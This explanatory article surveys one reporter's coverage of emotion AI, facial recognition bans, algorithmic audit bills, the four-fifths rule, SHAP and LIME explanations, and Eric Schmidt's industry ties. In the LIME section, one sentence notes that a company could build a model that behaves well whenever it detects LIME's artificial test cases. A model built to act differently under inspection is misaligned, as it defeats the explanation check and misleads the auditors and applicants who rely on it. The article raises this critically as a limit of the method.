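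Averaging over a group doesn't remove bias. Lauren Rhue, an information systems scientist, tested two commercial services on photos of professional basketball players. Face++, a Chinese service, identified Black players as angry twice as often as white players. A school using a service with the same bias could get a misleading picture of a whole class's emotions.

Intel's system also needed students to keep their cameras on. Dancey said some students didn't want others to see where or how they lived, and that video could cost them money if they were using a mobile hotspot. She would refuse to use the system, and worried that a college might use a teacher's "comprehension quotient" in promotion decisions.

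Aslan said Intel didn't want the technology to become a surveillance system. Nandita Sampath, a policy analyst at Consumer Reports, replied that a teacher or administrator could still use it to penalize students, and she wondered whether students could contest a wrong result. Sampath's argument is stronger, because Intel's intentions don't bind a college that has the data, and a student would find it very hard to prove they hadn't been bored.

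### What happened after the articles

The clearest effect of Kaye's reporting was a campaign against Zoom. In May, the digital rights group Fight for the Future (2022) and 27 other organizations published the *Letter to Zoom on Emotion Analysis Software*, which they said was a response to Protocol's report. They called emotion analysis pseudoscience and warned that employers and schools might punish people for "expressing the wrong emotions". They asked Zoom to commit by May 20 to not using it, and pointed out that the company had previously canceled face-tracking features over privacy concerns.

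Zoom didn't answer TechTarget's request for comment. It also didn't respond when the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre invited it to reply to the letter, as the center recorded in *Zoom plans to add emotion tracking features*. The campaign got plenty of coverage, but there is no sign that Zoom made the commitment the campaign asked for.

The critics were sometimes imprecise about what Zoom had already released. Biometric Update's *Affective computing draws Intel’s attention, prompts debate* summarized another Protocol article, whose author it didn't name, about the difference between sentiment analysis and emotion recognition. Rana el Kaliouby, who co-founded the emotion AI company Affectiva, said that sentiment analysis works on text while emotion recognition analyzes faces. Nazanin Andalibi of the University of Michigan thought the two were more similar than that, since both look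 for signs of what a person feels. Fight for the Future changed the wording of its campaign, but its campaign director still objected to Zoom's existing tool because software that analyzes transcripts can also misjudge people with disabilities and non-native English speakers.

Intel sent Protocol an additional statement four days after the classroom story appeared. A spokesperson said the company had "no near-term plans to productize the technology" and was working with Class on further research. Aslan had already called the partnership a research proof of concept in the original article, so the statement was not clearly a retreat.

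On June 21, 2022, Microsoft announced a larger change. It would retire software that claimed to infer emotions from faces, along with features that estimated gender, age and several other attributes. Microsoft closed these features to new customers that day and let existing customers keep using them until June 30, 2023. It said that experts don't agree on a definition of emotions and that the link between an expression and a feeling doesn't hold across regions and demographic groups. Kaye's sources had raised these objections, among others, two months earlier.

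Kaye's articles did not necessarily cause Microsoft's decision. The Taipei Times (2022) reported that the company had been reviewing the science since at least the previous year, and Fortune traced the wider review of Microsoft's AI standards back two years. Microsoft's announcement doesn't mention Protocol.

Microsoft also kept an exception for accessibility tools such as Seeing AI, an app that describes the world to people with visual impairments. The science is no stronger in that setting, but the user is usually in the conversation and can weigh the software's guess against everything else they hear. Protocol returned to the subject in an article that July. EPIC's *Amid debate, Microsoft and Google continue to use emotion-detection AI, with limits* (2022) preserves the article's headline but again omits the author's name.

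### Emotion AI at work and school in 2026

The European Union has since gone further than Microsoft. Its AI Act prohibits the use of AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. EPIC supported the prohibition in comments to the Dutch data protection authority and described harm from these systems in both places. A European school would probably break the law if it used a system like Intel's to look for boredom. The rules on emotion recognition concern biometric data, such as faces and voices, so they probably wouldn't cover a tool that analyzed only the words in a transcript. The dispute over what to call Zoom's product therefore has legal consequences in Europe.

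The Irish Times noted in August 2026 that the United States has no equivalent ban. The newspaper mentioned Imentiv AI, a California start-up that offers to read job candidates' emotions from their faces and voices, a use that Sybill's chief executive had considered unethical. Tech Brew's *Workplace surveillance gets an emotional upgrade* described MorphCast, an app that analyzes the emotions of people in meetings, and similar tools in fast-food workers' headsets. American employers may not have to tell workers about these tools.

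Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia have filed patents in recent years for ways to record expressions or infer emotions. Companies never sell most of what they patent, so the filings are weak evidence about future products. But they suggest that Microsoft's withdrawal in 2022 didn't end its interest in the subject.

### Facial recognition and the Portland ban

Facial recognition identifies a person, or verifies their identity, from a face. It may use the same camera as emotion AI, but its mistakes are easier to prove, because no video can prove whether a student was bored. Police held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking after a false match, although she was eight months pregnant and video showed that the suspect was not pregnant. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests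 in the United States by March 2026.

No Protocol article by Kaye specifically about facial recognition has turned up, though her FTC story touched on it through the Everalbum case. Most of her known work on the subject comes from 2020, when she was a freelance reporter in Portland and the city was considering a ban. Silicon Florist's *Roundup* (2020) lists her OneZero article first among the coverage and says she had followed the story closely from the beginning.

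Portland's city council passed two ordinances unanimously in September 2020. One banned city bureaus, including the police, from using facial recognition. The other, which took effect in January 2021, extended the ban to private businesses in places open to the public, such as stores, banks and hotels. Other American cities had restricted only their own agencies. Portland also let people sue businesses that broke the rule.

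In her podcast *Banned in PDX*, Kaye followed the proposal to the vote, covering both its opponents and people who feared surveillance. She reported that Amazon, which sold facial recognition software, had spent $24,000 on lobbying against the ban. She also examined the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank with connections to Amazon that had argued for police use of the technology. Another episode covered a local convenience store chain that already used facial recognition and was considering closing its Portland stores overnight because of the ban.

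GeekWire reported that Amazon had met with city staff but submitted no public testimony. The foundation, whose board included top lobbyists for Amazon and Microsoft, had published an opinion piece in The Oregonian that presented facial recognition as a way to find missing people and catch identity thieves. Readers needed to know about those connections to judge the argument, which may have had merit.

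Local business groups made a narrower request. They wanted an exemption for uses that customers consented to, such as automated hotel check-in. That seems reasonable when guests choose to use the machine. It would work less well at a store entrance, where a camera has to scan everyone's face to find the customers who agreed.

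## Algorithm audits, bias tests and industry influence on AI rules

In February 2022, Kaye covered a Senate bill that, unlike Portland's outright ban on one technology, would have let companies keep their automated systems as long as they studied how those systems affected people.

### The Algorithmic Accountability Act

Protocol published Kaye's *This Senate Bill Would Force Companies To Audit AI Used for Housing* on February 8, 2022, the week after Senator Ron Wyden introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022. The bill would have required companies to assess the automated systems they use for decisions about people's jobs, finances and housing. Kaye pointed out that key advisers inside the FTC, which would enforce the bill, already favored its approach.

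Democrats introduced new versions in both houses of Congress in 2025. According to *S. 2164*, Legisletter's summary of the Senate version, the bill covers companies that have averaged more than $50 million in annual receipts or $250 million in equity value over three years, and companies that hold identifying information on more than a million people, households or devices. The thresholds are much lower for developers that build systems for those companies, at $5 million in receipts or $25 million in equity. A start-up with $6 million in revenue would have to comply if it sold résumé-screening software to a large bank.

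The bill applies to "critical decisions", which affect whether people can get something important or what they have to pay for it. It lists housing, jobs, schooling, healthcare and family planning, along with legal help, financial services and essential utilities. A covered company would have to evaluate a system before launch and keep evaluating it afterwards. It would test whether the system performs differently by race, sex, age, disability and several other characteristics, examine the privacy risks, and consult outsiders, including advocates for the people affected. It would send the FTC a summary before launch and another every year, and the FTC would run a public database of the summaries.

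The bill would require companies to evaluate whether people, such as rejected loan applicants, can opt out of an automated decision or appeal it. But it wouldn't give them the right to do either, as Legisletter's *H.R. 5511* notes of the House version.

The FTC could treat violations as unfair or deceptive practices, and state attorneys general could sue on behalf of their residents. The FTC would also get a technology bureau with at least 50 staff. The agency would have two years to write the rules, which would take effect two years after that.

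By mid-2026 neither bill had left committee. The Senate version had seven cosponsors and the House version 28, all of them Democrats, while Republicans held the majority on both committees. The bills will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes them first.

Protocol quoted Ben Winters of EPIC, who said the 2022 bill aimed at "a baseline of transparency and accountability". That modest description was apt, because companies would not need government approval to use a system and the public would mainly gain information.

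### Audits and impact assessments

The headline of Kaye's article uses the word "audit", but the bill calls for impact assessments, which companies carry out themselves. In an audit, an outside party usually checks the system against a stated standard.

Suppose a bank uses a model to approve loans. The bank's impact assessment could record that it trained the model on its own past decisions, considered leaving out postal codes, and rejected the advice of a tenants' group. An auditor who received only a list of loan decisions would learn none of this, but could discover that the bank had miscalculated its approval rates or left out a group for which the results looked bad. The assessment gives a fuller account, but readers have to trust the bank for most of it, much as they had to trust Google about its ethics reviews.

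New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers who use automated hiring or promotion tools to get a bias audit from an independent auditor and publish a summary of the results, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *New York City Mandates AI Bias Analysis* (2023). The state comptroller found in December 2025 that the responsible city agency had enforced the law badly, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a technology vendor's article. In *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), DLA Piper told employers they might now expect more investigations and penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. Law firms and vendors profit when employers worry about compliance, so their forecasts of stricter enforcement deserve some caution.

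The White House said in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month to monitor model safety, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The commitment is part of an accord that Semafor called "nonbinding", as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

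### What companies wanted from the rules

BSA, a software industry trade group, reposted the opening of Kaye's article on its site. The group didn't oppose the bill outright. Craig Albright, its vice president of legislative strategy, told Kaye that BSA wanted to work with the sponsors so that any law "clearly targets high risk systems" and sensibly divides responsibility between the companies that develop systems and those that use them.

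Both requests are reasonable in principle, because a developer of general software can't foresee every use and a customer can't inspect how the developer trained a model. But a company can avoid much of the law without opposing it if it gets to define "high risk" narrowly or pass most of the duties to its customers.

Google made a similar argument in Europe that summer, while the European Union was drafting its AI Act. The dispute was over general-purpose AI, meaning models that people can use for many tasks. TIME quoted a document in which Google told EU officials that such systems "are not themselves high-risk" because nobody intends them for a specific purpose. Under that argument, the duties would fall on whoever applied the model to a task such as hiring, often a smaller company with less access to the model. Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023) also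 described earlier lobbying to let companies assess high-risk systems themselves. The Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying, but its evidence for Google's position is the company's own document, which it obtained through a freedom of information request.

No Protocol article by Kaye on New York's hiring law or the EU's AI Act has turned up. Her known reporting on AI rules from that year includes coverage of BSA's reply and the Chamber of Commerce's objections to algorithm deletion. She had earlier covered Amazon's lobbying in Portland, where the company tried to stop a rule altogether.

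### How the four-fifths rule works

Audits and assessments both need a way to measure bias, and many fairness tools borrowed one from US employment law. Under the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's 1978 guidelines, a group's selection rate counts as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths (80%) of the highest group's rate.

Suppose an employer selects 50 of 100 applicants from one group and 35 of 100 from another. The second group's selection rate is 70% of the first's, which is below the 80% threshold and so counts as evidence of adverse impact. The employer would have needed to select at least 40 applicants from the second group to reach the threshold.

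The ratio doesn't account for sample size. If the employer selects five of ten applicants from one group and three of ten from the other, the ratio is 0.60, which looks worse than 0.70. But picking eight of the 20 applicants at random would produce a gap at least that large about 65% of the time. With large samples, an employer can pass even when chance could hardly explain the difference. For example, selecting 5,000 of 10,000 applicants from one group and 4,200 of 10,000 from another gives a passing ratio of 0.84.

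The ratio also doesn't measure how the employer chose. An employer that chose at random from a large pool of applicants would usually pass. So would one that picked the best candidates from one group and the worst from the other at similar rates. A test of skills the job requires might fail. The guidelines allow for some of this, since they say only that agencies will "generally" regard a ratio under 80% as evidence, and that smaller gaps may also matter.

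Results can look fair for each group and still be unfair to people who belong to two of them. Researchers call this fairness gerrymandering. In this invented example, the selection rates by race are identical, and so are the rates by sex:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 80 of 200 |
| White applicants | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 80 of 200 |
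| Total | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 160 of 400 |

The employer selected Black women and white men at only 60% of the rate for Black men, but a tool that checks race and sex separately reports a perfect ratio of 1.0 for each.

Outside hiring, it may be unclear which outcome to count. If a system flags 1% of one group and 2% of another for suspected benefit fraud, people in the second group are twice as likely to face an investigation. But if the tool counts the people who weren't flagged, the rates are 99% and 98%, the ratio is about 0.99, and the system passes easily.

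Kaye wrote about these tools for Protocol in June 2022. In a one-sentence summary of her article, the Inclusive Design Research Centre attributed the problem partly to removing human judgment from the process. She could develop the argument at much greater length after she left journalism.

### The World Privacy Forum study

In *Risky Analysis* (2023), Kaye and Pam Dixon examined what they call AI governance tools, which are questionnaires, written guidance and software that people use to assess an AI system or reduce its risks. They concentrated on tools that governments and international organizations publish, because a method gains authority when an official body publishes it. More than 38% of the tools they reviewed mentioned, recommended or incorporated at least one of three methods that researchers had found problematic: the four-fifths rule, SHAP and LIME.

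Kaye told Tech Policy Press, in the interview *How To Assess AI Governance Tools* (Hendrix, 2024), that the 38% figure referred to 18 tools. That works out to seven tools. She described those seven as including "faulty AI fixes", which is stronger than the study's definition, because a passing mention was enough to count. IAPP's *The well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools* gave the example of a 2021 paper by NITI Aayog, an Indian government think tank, that referred only briefly to SHAP and LIME. The 18 tools weren't a random sample, so the 38% shows that the problem had reached official guidance but doesn't measure how common it was worldwide.

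Kaye and Dixon called these uses "off-label", by analogy with a doctor prescribing a drug for a condition regulators haven't approved it for. Off-label prescriptions sometimes help patients, and a hiring rule might likewise occasionally be useful in lending. But they objected that governments were recommending such uses without testing them or warning anyone about the limits.

Singapore went beyond recommending a method by including one in government software. Kaye told Hendrix that the software, AI Verify, had at some point incorporated a "disparate impact remover" connected with IBM that relied on the 80% rule, a threshold from American employment law.

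#### SHAP

SHAP, short for Shapley Additive exPlanations, assigns each of a model's inputs a share of the credit for its output. It adapts a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1951 for dividing credit among players in a cooperative game.

Suppose an invented loan model has an average score of 50. For one applicant, knowing only her income would raise the expected score to 70, knowing only her debts would raise it to 60, and knowing both gives her actual score of 90. If income comes first, it adds 20 points and debt then adds another 20. If debt comes first, it adds 10 and income then adds 30. SHAP averages each factor's contribution over the two orders, so income gets 25 points and debt gets 15. Together they account for the 40 points between the average score and hers.

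The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends on what the modeler counts as a player. Suppose the modeler enters the applicant's income twice, once as a monthly figure and once as an annual one. Whichever comes second adds nothing. Averaged over all six possible orders, each income figure gets about 11.7 points and debt gets 16.7. Debt is now the most important factor in the explanation, even though the applicant and her score are the same.

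SHAP values are also easy to misread. An income value of 25 doesn't mean an applicant would lose 25 points if she lost her job, and a rejected applicant can't learn from it what to change. Kaye and Dixon cited a survey in which many data scientists who used SHAP-based tools couldn't accurately describe what the values represented. Some trusted the tools anyway because they were popular.

#### LIME

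LIME, or Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, starts with one decision and randomly creates many slightly altered versions of the case. It runs the model on all of them, then fits a simple formula that approximates the model's outputs near the original case. The weights in the formula are the explanation. For example, if a small increase in debt usually lowers the score, debt gets a negative weight.

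LIME's simple formula may fit a complicated model badly, even near the one case being explained. LIME also generates the altered versions of a case randomly, so running it again on the same decision can produce a different explanation, which is a problem for an applicant who wants to appeal. A company could also manipulate the results by building a model that behaves well whenever it detects the artificial cases.

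Developers can still use SHAP and LIME to look for faults, since a strange explanation gives them something to investigate. The tools have to meet a much higher standard if they are used to justify a decision to the person affected. Some researchers argue that high-stakes decisions should instead use models people can understand directly, which avoids relying on these tools when such a model works well enough.

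### What the study changed, and the tools in use

The study also found the three methods in the catalogue of AI tools run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. It counted at least 12 affected entries, while IAPP put the number at 15. Karine Perset, who leads the OECD's work on AI governance, told IAPP that the OECD agreed with the concerns but couldn't vet every tool. That is understandable for a large catalogue, but governments are likely to read a listing as an endorsement.

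Kaye and Dixon wanted publishers to label each tool with its developer, test results, suitable uses and who paid for it. Kaye said companies should help design the measures but shouldn't be "grading their own homework". She liked Chile's purchasing rules, under which the public agency chooses the fairness metric before it buys an AI system, so the vendor can't choose one that favors its product.

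Her later research looked at what happens when officials use such tools. Kaye reported that Canada's employment and transportation agencies, its veterans department and its national police had put automated systems through the government's Algorithmic Impact Assessment. In Chile, she studied SUSESO, a public agency that was automating medical claims. Digital Government Hub summarized the case as a balance between ethical concerns and cost-focused purchasing criteria.

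In *Uncovering Areas for AI Governance Tools Refinement through Real-World Use Case Analysis* (2025), which compared Canada, Chile and Singapore, Kaye concluded that publishers should assess tools before release but that some faults may appear only in use. This softens the 2023 study's message a little. It also suggests that the Algorithmic Accountability Act's two years of rule-writing wouldn't be enough to get the assessments right, and that the FTC would have to keep revising them.

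### Eric Schmidt's investments and advice

Industry can also influence AI policy from inside government. In a late 2022 investigation for Protocol, Kaye examined former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's AI investments, government advisory posts and warnings about China. Neither the article nor Schmidt's reply to it has been found, but other reporters and researchers have documented several of his financial ties.

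Schmidt chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to advise the government. A CNBC investigation, reposted by Newsio, found that he made a handful of direct investments in AI start-ups while chairman, including one in Beacon, which uses AI in freight logistics. A critic called this "absolutely" a conflict of interest. CNBC found no indication that Schmidt had broken ethics rules or the law. The commission was meant to draw on industry, and its members included Andy Jassy of Amazon and Safra Catz of Oracle.

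The Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry While Warning U.S* later reported that Schmidt's private foundation had put $17 million into an investment fund in 2019, when he was already leading the commission. The watchdog group presented this as a link to China's AI industry. A spokesperson for Hillhouse, the investment firm, told Quartz that the fund had never had exposure to "any pure AI companies". That statement does not rule out exposure to Chinese companies that use AI as part of a larger business.

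These ties show that Schmidt could profit from decisions he helped to shape, but not that he gave his advice in order to profit, and his investments gave him mixed incentives. More federal spending on AI might help American start-ups, though a freight company would benefit only indirectly. A harder line on China could hurt a fund with Chinese holdings, so someone who cared only about his portfolio would have had reason to say less about China.

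In 2020 Schmidt argued that China would lead the world in AI unless the United States spent billions more on research (Vanian, 2020, *Former Google chief Eric Schmidt warns of China's "high-tech authoritarianism"*). The commission finished its report the following year, and Schmidt, Work and colleagues presented its recommendations to two House subcommittees (*Joint Written Testimony*, 2021). Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, told The Wire China that people read this report, unlike many government reports, partly because of who had written it (*The Bridge Builder*, 2022).

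In a 2022 essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Schmidt argued that open societies are especially vulnerable because they depend on poorly secured networks, and that military AI could make conflicts between rivals harder to predict and limit. He wanted a national strategy to preserve American leadership, but he also wanted the rivals to explore limits on AI and keep working together where their interests overlap.

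In *Eric Schmidt Is Building the Perfect AI War-Fighting Machine*, Knight (2023) thought Schmidt might be uniquely well placed to understand what the Pentagon needed, but noted that his industry ties raised questions. His expertise and his ties come from the same career. Most people who have run large technology companies own technology shares, but a government that wants their advice could require them to publish their holdings and stay out of decisions that directly affect those holdings. Readers could then judge the advice without guessing at the motive.
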